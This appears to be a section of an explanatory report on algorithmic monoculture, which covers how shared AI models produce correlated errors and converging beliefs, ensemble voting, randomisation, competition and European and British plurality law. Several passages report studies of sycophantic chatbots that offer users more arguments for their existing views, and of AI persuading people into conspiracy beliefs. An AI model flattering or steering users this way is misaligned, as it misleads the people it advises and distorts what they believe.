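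Frequent agreement among advisers can be a sign that they share errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. If 20 of them are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will take each side about 61% of the time. Advisers who hardly ever split this way are either answering easy questions or making the same mistakes. A user can't tell which from a single question, because a unanimous answer looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

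Different beliefs about whether sources are independent can also divide people. Suppose five assistants, each right 80% of the time, all answer yes to a question on which people are undecided. Someone who thinks the five are independent should become 99.9% sure. Someone who thinks they share one model should become only 80% sure, and someone who suspects that the model's maker has slanted it may stay undecided. Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025), in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence*, argue that people who reason sensibly can diverge in this way after seeing the same evidence.

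### Whether decisions end up closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann measured whether people end up closer to one another, whereas the experiments on persuasion and correlation neglect measure how far individuals move. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some chatted with an AI before deciding while others didn't. The researchers compared the two groups by the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

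The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected it to widen. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in ten of the 30 decisions, and widening was in only one.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery, allow for it and still learn from the information. Users' choices moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts, and the chat made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. When the researchers told the chatbot to flatter more, it brought people's choices together less, but didn't drive them further apart than having no chat.

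This is good evidence that AI advice can make choices more alike, across a much wider range of decisions than most experiments cover. It doesn't show that sharing one model is the cause, because the main comparison was with getting no advice, and advice from several independent human experts might have made choices more alike too. The participants also made each decision within minutes. Neither the experiments described here nor Qiu and colleagues' analysis of ChatGPT logs tracks a population's beliefs over months or years.

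### When thinking alike is an improvement

Suppose 600 people in a town of 1,000 know that a vaccine is safe and the other 400 believe false stories about it. If an assistant that reports the medical evidence correctly persuades half of the 400, the town's beliefs become more alike and more accurate. People who disagree about what to do can at least start from the same facts. Social media can show each group different claims, and a few assistants that tell everyone roughly what experts think could reverse some of that fragmentation.

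Some evidence supports this optimistic view. Conlon and Schwardmann found that convergence came with greater accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper cites research in which AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy beliefs, but also research in which it persuaded people to adopt them, so the benefit depends on what the model argues for. Ordinary AI answers also don't always reflect expert opinion, as Agnoli and colleagues found when they tested AI Overviews on health questions.

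Agreement with the experts is harder to defend when the experts are wrong. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. The Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused many of them, and were eventually proved right. An AI assistant relying on the medical literature of 1980 would have given nearly every patient and doctor the wrong explanation and cited good references for it. When people hold different views, someone may hold the right one by accident or stubbornness, but that can't happen if everyone accepts the experts' mistake.

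How much this matters depends on whose views converge. Researchers corrected the mistake about ulcers, and they could have done so even if every patient had believed the textbook. The public can safely accept expert opinion as long as the experts keep arguing among themselves. The risk is greater if researchers consult the same few assistants about which ideas are worth testing, because a society would then explore too little, as in Hedden and Raghavan's model. What patients believe also matters, because they supply evidence. A patient may never report a rash to a doctor if an assistant says a drug can't have caused it.

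One advantage of an assistant over a textbook is that a reader can ask it for the best arguments against the standard view. This helps only people who think to ask and who get a fair account of the minority's case.

### When users move apart

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists belief homogenisation, in which people's views become more alike, as a separate threat from belief reinforcement, in which an assistant confirms what each person already thinks. GPT-4o reinforced beliefs in this way during the days when an update made it flatter users.

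There is limited evidence that ordinary assistants reinforce beliefs this way. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised political issues. Standard models had no effect on attitudes, while models set up to flatter or contradict people sometimes did. They also describe a study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which found that people were less willing to repair a personal conflict after talking to a flattering AI than after talking to one designed not to flatter. That comparison doesn't show whether the flattering AI was worse than no AI.

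Commercial pressure doesn't clearly favour more flattery either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that newer ones were no more sycophantic than older ones. Participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The views of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than other people's, which suggests they had learned to allow for flattery.

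A model can personalise its arguments for a fixed position, or it can adapt the position itself, telling one user that a tax is fair and another that it isn't. There is better evidence on the first kind. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models argued for positions the researchers had chosen, and giving them information about a person made their arguments only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. The advisers that drifted towards their users' views did something like the second kind, and their users' behaviour didn't change, but a single conversation can't show the effect of years of such advice.

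People who choose different assistants could also move apart in their views. AIhub notes that biased writing tools could shift opinion in different ways depending on which ones people use. If voters on the left preferred one company's assistant and voters on the right another's, opinions within each side could become more alike while the two sides moved further apart. According to the Reuters Institute, 16% of very left-wing people and 15% of very right-wing people already use chatbots for news each week, which is above average.

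### Telling convergence from fragmentation

A change in average opinion can't show whether people are converging. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, whose support for a policy averages 30 and 70 out of 100. The table shows three ways an assistant could change their views.

| What the assistant does | Camps afterwards | Average opinion | Gap between camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 and 70 | 50 | 40 |
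| Draws everyone halfway towards 60 | 45 and 65 | 55 | 20 |
| Moves everyone up by 10 | 40 and 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Confirms each camp's view | 20 and 80 | 50 | 60 |

The assistant that changes the average view most leaves the gap between camps unchanged, while the one that divides people most doesn't change the average. A study therefore has to record each person's views before and after using the assistant, and report the spread within each camp as well as the distance between camps. It also needs to include factual questions and record which wrong answer each person gives, because people can become more divided about policy while adopting the same false belief about history.

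Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, review the evidence for three ways in which AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (leaving mental work to a machine), and feedback loops in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output. They write that these loops already make what people and AI systems draw on more uniform, and may later cause fragmentation. Their greater confidence about uniformity seems right for text and ideas, since experiments on stories and essays have found people's work becoming more alike. That confidence is less secure for beliefs, because the most direct result, from Conlon and Schwardmann, concerns short decisions in which convergence came with better answers. Yang and colleagues also think AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, though not by default.

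A stronger test would randomly assign people to use the same assistant, a mixture of assistants or none, and follow their beliefs for a year or more. The mixed group is needed to separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of getting advice. Such a trial would be difficult because too few people would be willing to do without assistants. Researchers could also survey users when a company releases a new model to some of them a few weeks before others. Comparing the two groups could show whether the early users' beliefs had moved towards the new model's answers and become more alike.

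## Remedies: more varied models, more varied sources and plurality law

The most direct remedy is to use more than one model. A search company or a school could put each question to models from several developers and pass on the majority's answer, and a person can do the same by hand. If one model in five gets a date wrong, the other four outvote it.

### Voting among models

Voting among models helps less when they often make the same mistakes. Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine developers on a mix of common benchmarks in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 if they came from the same developer and 0.46 if they came from different ones. The effective-number formula counts five models from one developer as 1.6 independent models, and five from five developers as 1.8. An unlimited number of developers would raise the figure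 only to 2.2. On a harder test, the two correlations were closer, at 0.40 and 0.38.

Tests on other tasks give similar or worse results. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged whether software packages involve cryptography. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave advice on trading shares. The table compares these models with the nine that Kohli tested.

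| Task | Models | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Spotting software that involves cryptography (*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*) | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Trading advice on shares (*Unanimously Bullish*) | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The trading advice is an extreme case, perhaps because a falling market makes every optimistic forecast wrong at once. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, while a majority of independent advisers of the same quality would have been right 64.9% of the time.

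Most of the gain from adding models comes from the first few. In Kohli's tests, five models provided 90% of the independence of all nine. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even with access to the right answers. Kohli also calculated the effective number for human annotators, which was between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This suggests that people's errors overlap too, but less than models' errors. The comparison slightly favours people, because the majority view of 100 annotators decided which answers were right.

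Voting among models rarely beats the best single model. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models got 88.0% of medical questions right, while the best single model got 88.3% at about a tenth of the cost. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best one, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so that option often won. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, combining the best five or seven models gained about one percentage point. According to *RAL2M* (2026), voting can even add errors when several weaker models with the same flaw outvote a stronger one.

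These comparisons assume that somebody already knows which model is best. A hospital that didn't know could have polled all twelve models and come within half a point of the best result on the medical questions, but at ten times the price.

### What an average overlap hides

The effective number also leaves out how often all the models are wrong together, which matters a great deal to a society. Suppose three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on 20, and any two of them are both wrong on 10. The correlation is then 0.375 and the effective number is 1.7. The table shows two very different situations that fit these figures.

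| | All pairs share the same ten errors | Each pair shares a different ten |
|---|---|---|
| Questions all three get wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Questions the majority gets wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Answer is right, given that all three agree | 86% | 100% |

In the left column, nobody has the right answer to ten of the questions. In the right column, somebody has the right answer to every question, and people who trust only unanimous answers are never misled, but the majority is wrong three times as often as in the left column.

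Chen therefore argues that buyers should look at how often all the models are wrong at once. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more often than 100% minus this rate. Chen gave open-ended mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including several of the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The rate was 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for graduate-level science questions without answer options. Because the mathematics figure rests on only 17 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The figure also includes problems on which the models gave different wrong answers, where a person comparing them would have had reason to doubt them.

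On Chen's two main tests of 15 models, always picking a model that answered correctly would have gained 4 and 12 points over the best single model. But Chen's software for choosing a model for each question barely improved the scores. When GPT-5-mini chose based on a description of each model's strengths, it sent every question to the best overall model.

### A second model as an alarm

A second model is more useful for detecting errors than for outvoting them. When two average models from different companies agreed on a Stanford leaderboard question, they were right about 86% of the time, compared with 71% for one model alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right about 95% of the time when they agreed. A product could give an answer only when two models agree, and otherwise pass the question to a stronger model or a person. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free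 Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a version of this that uses one model to score how unlikely another's answer is. The check doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a company could run it on every question.

Flagging questions on which two such models disagree would raise many false alarms, because they would disagree on 31% of questions, including many that the first had answered correctly. It would also miss the errors they share, which reach the most people.

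Choosing a second model for its accuracy alone can make correlated errors worse. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that the most accurate models would make the best ensemble if their errors were independent. Because their errors are correlated, a weaker model that makes different mistakes can improve the ensemble more than a stronger one. On one medical question about how materials move along a nerve fibre, a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% got the right answer, while a group with an average of 81%, nearly all of them GPT models, got it wrong.

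Turkmen and colleagues also calculate the error that would remain with an unlimited number of equally correlated models. If each is right 80% of the time, and the correlation is the 0.78 that Chen found in mathematics, even the best way of combining them would be wrong 17% of the time. (Both papers measure this correlation on an underlying scale, so it isn't the correlation that the effective-number formula uses.)

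An ensemble can still be the best choice for one organisation, as it was in Hedden and Raghavan's simulated job market. It has a further weakness as a policy for a whole society, because if every school in a country used the same ensemble, pupils would all learn the same mistakes, though fewer of them.

### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers could instead try to make the models less alike. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether someone with a single dataset can train several accurate models that are rarely all wrong about the same person. Their example is a group of banks or employers that screen the same applicants.

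Whether more varied models help depends on why a model fails. Training involves chance, such as random starting values. If a model rejects a good applicant because of chance in training, a second model trained on the same data with new random values may accept them. But if the data include nobody like this applicant, every model trained on the data is likely to make the same mistake.

For mistakes that come from chance in training, Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of all the models failing shrinks exponentially as their number grows. The proof requires a training method whose predictions seldom change when it gets a different sample of data but the same random draw. If q is the probability that one model fails the applicant, ρ is how often the predictions change and k is the number of models, the probability that all of them fail is at most

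(2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, this comes to 0.3^k, or about one in 400 for five models, and the guarantee holds for at least 90% of the samples a developer might draw.

Retraining can't make up for missing data. Suppose one good applicant in 100 has an unusual career that the models can judge only if their training data includes careers like it. A sample of 300 records will include no such career about 5% of the time, and then all the models may reject these applicants. Reducing this risk to 1% takes about 460 records, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 690.

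The simplest remedy is to train each model on its own data. If three models trained on separate samples each fail an applicant 10% of the time, all three fail the same applicant only one time in 1,000. Cohen and colleagues argue that splitting a fixed amount of data in half to train two models often leaves fewer people failed by both than training one model on all of it and using it twice, even though each of the two is less accurate.

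This is hard to apply to foundation models. The theorems concern yes-or-no classification, and the developers of large language models want as much text as they can get. A company that trained on only half the web to differ from its rivals would probably lose customers to them. The measure also counts one correct model out of five as a success, which suits a borrower who needs only one bank to approve a loan, but a reader with one right answer and four wrong ones has no way of knowing which to believe.

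### Drawing lots

Randomness can make decisions differ even when everybody uses the same algorithm. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that fairness often calls for some randomness when a model decides who gets a job or a loan. Suppose five employers use the same screening tool, and it scores an applicant just below the cut-off. If they follow it strictly, all five reject the applicant. If each employer instead independently gives borderline applicants a 30% chance, this applicant has an 83% chance of passing at least one screening.

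Creel bases the case for randomising on contractualism, the view that a rule is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject it. On this view, people shut out everywhere could reasonably reject a system if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer. The fixed number of jobs limits this argument too, since a job given to one person is no longer available to another. Hedden and Raghavan add that a monoculture needn't be rigid, because firms often experiment with their algorithms and some algorithms give varying results.

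Choosing answers at random works badly for questions of fact. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure of one answer and 20% sure of another, and these figures are accurate. If it always gives the likelier answer, 800 people in a town of 1,000 are right on average, but everyone is wrong on one such question in five. If it gives each person an answer chosen at random in the same proportions, somebody always has the right answer, but only 680 people are right on average. It would be better to tell everyone both answers and how likely each is. Where there is no single right answer, as with story ideas or a choice of holiday, randomness does much less harm.

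### More sources, including local ones

Retrieval can also reduce shared errors, because models that read different documents are less likely to repeat the same mistake. Wright and colleagues found that it widened the range of claims in models' answers. But two companies' searches can miss the same page. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the brands that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models recommended and found an overlap of only 0.35, where 1 means identical lists. But when both left out a brand, they failed for the same reason 95.1% of the time, most often because neither had found it. A shopper who asks both assistants therefore gets more brands to choose from, but still misses those that neither search found.

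That points towards separate search indexes and direct access to sources that general search engines rank low, such as local newspapers, national archives and regulators' own texts. In July 2026 the EBU asked a United Nations forum on AI governance to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in national rules on AI, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The EBU also called for enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-written news.

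A good broadcaster would probably improve answers about its own country. But if every assistant in a country relied on one broadcaster, its mistakes would appear in all of them, so the request would help accuracy more than independence. Adding many unvetted sources would increase variety but could reduce accuracy, for example by including the Pravda network's sites. Local sources are also scarcest where people need them most. For example, an assistant may find no Greenlandic article on a topic.

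### Whether competition produces variety

If customers reward companies for being different, governments may not need to act. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models people who use AI to make things for sale and who earn less when others make the same thing. Suppose two designers use the same tool, which can suggest a product worth 3 or one worth 2, and they split the value if both choose the same product. Each would always make the product worth 3 if they weren't competing, but with competition each does best to choose it 80% of the time and the other 20%.

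Customers would benefit from more variety than this, because they gain from a product if at least one designer makes it. If both designers always make the better product, customers get 3. If the designers act in their own interest, customers get 3.6 on average, and if each designer chose the better product only 60% of the time, customers would get 3.8. Raghavan proves that, in general, more competitors and stiffer penalties for sameness increase variety, but always to less than would be best for society. He tested the predictions by having language models play Scattergories, a word game in which only answers that nobody else gives score points. The best model depended on the number of players, and weaker models still attracted some players.

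Raghavan concludes that sameness is unlikely to last in competitive markets, but this depends on competitors being worse off when they produce the same thing. In his example of an exception, teachers who use AI to write homework have no reason to avoid each other's questions until some teachers publish the answers online.

Models have difficulty giving different answers even when they are given a reason to. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. One group only had to give a valid answer, a second was offered a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and a third was offered a reward for giving a different one. The people could win a dollar, while the models were only told in their instructions that there was a reward. The table shows how often two partners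 gave the same answer.

| Partners | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models responded to the reward for differing, and their written reasoning often mentioned choosing something obscure. But copies of the same model still gave the same answer almost seven times as often as people did. Match rates between copies ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Google's Gemma 3, which barely changed its behaviour. Raising the models' randomness setting helped, though people still did better. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies of one model matched only 12% of the time and different models 3%. So the models could produce enough alternatives but didn't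 use them unprompted.

The experiment is stronger evidence for mixing models than the voting results are. Pairing different models cut matches from 27% to 8%, close to the human figure. But naming a flower has many acceptable answers, while a factual question usually has one.

In markets, giving AI agents more information can reduce correlated choices more than varying the models does. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 companies whose AI agents chose among 20 freight carriers for 30 days. Given the same carriers, agents running on GPT, Claude and Gemini all favoured the same one on the first day. Splitting the companies among the three models had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the business became, although five to ten runs per condition could have missed a small effect. Showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity cut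 concentration by a third and doubled the companies' gains.

Freight customers spread across carriers because a full lorry gives them a reason to choose another. But any number of people can use the same fact, so competition gives AI developers no reason to make their models differ for the sake of variety. Developers would gain from being right where their rivals are wrong, but only if customers could tell.

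### What the law reaches

Most European and British rules on media and digital markets deal with ownership, access or payment. They affect shared errors indirectly, if at all.

The European Media Freedom Act, whose main provisions have applied since August 2025, requires EU countries to assess how media mergers would affect pluralism and editorial independence. The test covers mergers involving online platforms through which people reach the news, so it could matter if such a platform bought a publisher. It would not apply if ten separately owned newspapers all used the same model to answer readers' questions, because licensing a model is not a merger.

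The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search, to assess the risks their services pose to media pluralism and public debate. A chat assistant has this duty only if the European Commission designates it. Each company assesses its own service, so two accurate assessments might not reveal that the services make the same mistakes. The Act also gives approved researchers the right to request data on these risks, which they could use to compare services.

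The Digital Markets Act, which restricts what the largest technology companies can do to competitors, requires Google to share search data with rival search engines on fair terms. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google should do this and whether chatbot makers qualify to receive the data. Sharing this data could help smaller companies survive, but it could also make their answers more alike, because rivals that learn from what people search for and click on Google may retrieve the same pages.

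In October 2025, the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google a special status in search that lets the authority impose rules on the company. The status covers AI Overviews but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed letting publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews, which would strengthen their position in negotiations over payment. This could increase or reduce errors. If good publishers withdrew, Overviews would have to rely on weaker pages, but if Google paid them to stay, they could afford more original reporting.

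Ofcom, the British media regulator, measures plurality largely by surveying people about the news sources they use. It has also grouped news brands by who produces their content. The production company ITN has long made news programmes for competing channels, so counting channels alone would overstate the variety. Ofcom's surveys or Prat's power index could likewise group AI assistants by the model that writes their answers. This would show how many people depend on the same model, but not whether different models make the same mistakes.

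Of the measures in this section, only publicly funded models could supply different answers. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, has open weights and openly documented training data. A public developer can use unusual data even if that means lower sales, and can leave out material that commercial models include, as TildeOpen's developers did with sanctioned Russian sites. The main objection is that public models also learn largely from the web. If they make the same mistakes as commercial models and some extra ones, they increase the number of suppliers without adding an independent source.

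### Measuring the overlap

Checking whether a public model or a second company's assistant is independent requires comparing its errors with those of other models. Kim and colleagues point out that this needs no new data, because developers already run their models on the same benchmark questions. They urge leaderboard publishers to track error overlap continuously. They also note that laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 already require audits of hiring algorithms, but that hardly anyone has studied errors across models or the effect of several firms using the same model.

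Even collecting fresh answers is cheap. Chen spent about $560 in total, including on abandoned experiments, to test up to 67 models. A regulator or benchmark publisher could issue a report each year with the following figures:

| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| For each pair of models, how often both are wrong and how often they give the same wrong answer | How much a person learns by checking one against the other |
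| How often all the leading models are wrong, and how often they agree on the error | How often a society would have no right answer to find |
| The same figures by subject and language | Topics on which models are far more alike than on average |
| People's answers to the same questions | Whether models share more errors than the people they replace |
| The same questions put to finished products | Whether retrieval and each company's own documents make answers differ |
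| Results before and after major updates | Whether one release has changed many products at once |

The most useful part might be a list of questions that every model gets wrong in the same way. Developers could correct those mistakes, and teachers or journalists could warn people about them. The publisher would have to keep other questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on the test. The test would also reveal hidden relationships between models, such as the likely one between the Google and Writer models.

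Jo and colleagues showed that estimates of overlap change with assumptions about how hard the questions are, which is why the human answers matter. A developer could also lower its overlap score by making mistakes that other models don't, so the report would have to show accuracy too. Publishing the figures wouldn't reduce overlap by itself, but it would give buyers a reason to prefer a model that is right where the others are wrong, an advantage that competition doesn't reward while nobody can see it.

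### The price of variety

One objection to any attempt to force variety is that the alternatives may be worse. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, accuracy mattered more to firms than variety did. A rule that spread users evenly across models would move many people away from the best one.

Suppose the best model is right 90% of the time and four others are right 85% of the time. If everyone in a town of 1,000 uses the best model, 100 people are mistaken on average, and the whole town is mistaken on one question in ten. If a fifth of the town uses each model, 140 people are mistaken on average, but if the models' errors are independent, the whole town is almost never wrong at once. If all five models fail together on 5% of questions, as Chen's did in mathematics, using varied models halves the number of questions on which the whole town is wrong, but 40 more people are mistaken on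 average. If the four alternatives are right only 70% of the time, 160 more people are mistaken.

The objection to using more varied models is strong when the alternatives are much less accurate, when their errors overlap with the best model's, or when nobody compares the answers. It is weaker when several models are almost equally good and a shared mistake would be hard to notice or undo. The leading developers' models may be close enough in quality that using several would lose little accuracy, but the errors of accurate models also overlap most.

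Much of the benefit of varied models is available without moving anyone to a worse one, because a different model can check the best model's work. A school system could let pupils use the most accurate assistant and have another developer's model mark a sample of their tests. If the two models' errors overlapped as much as those of average models did on the Stanford questions, the marking would expose about two thirds of the mistakes pupils had learned from the assistant.
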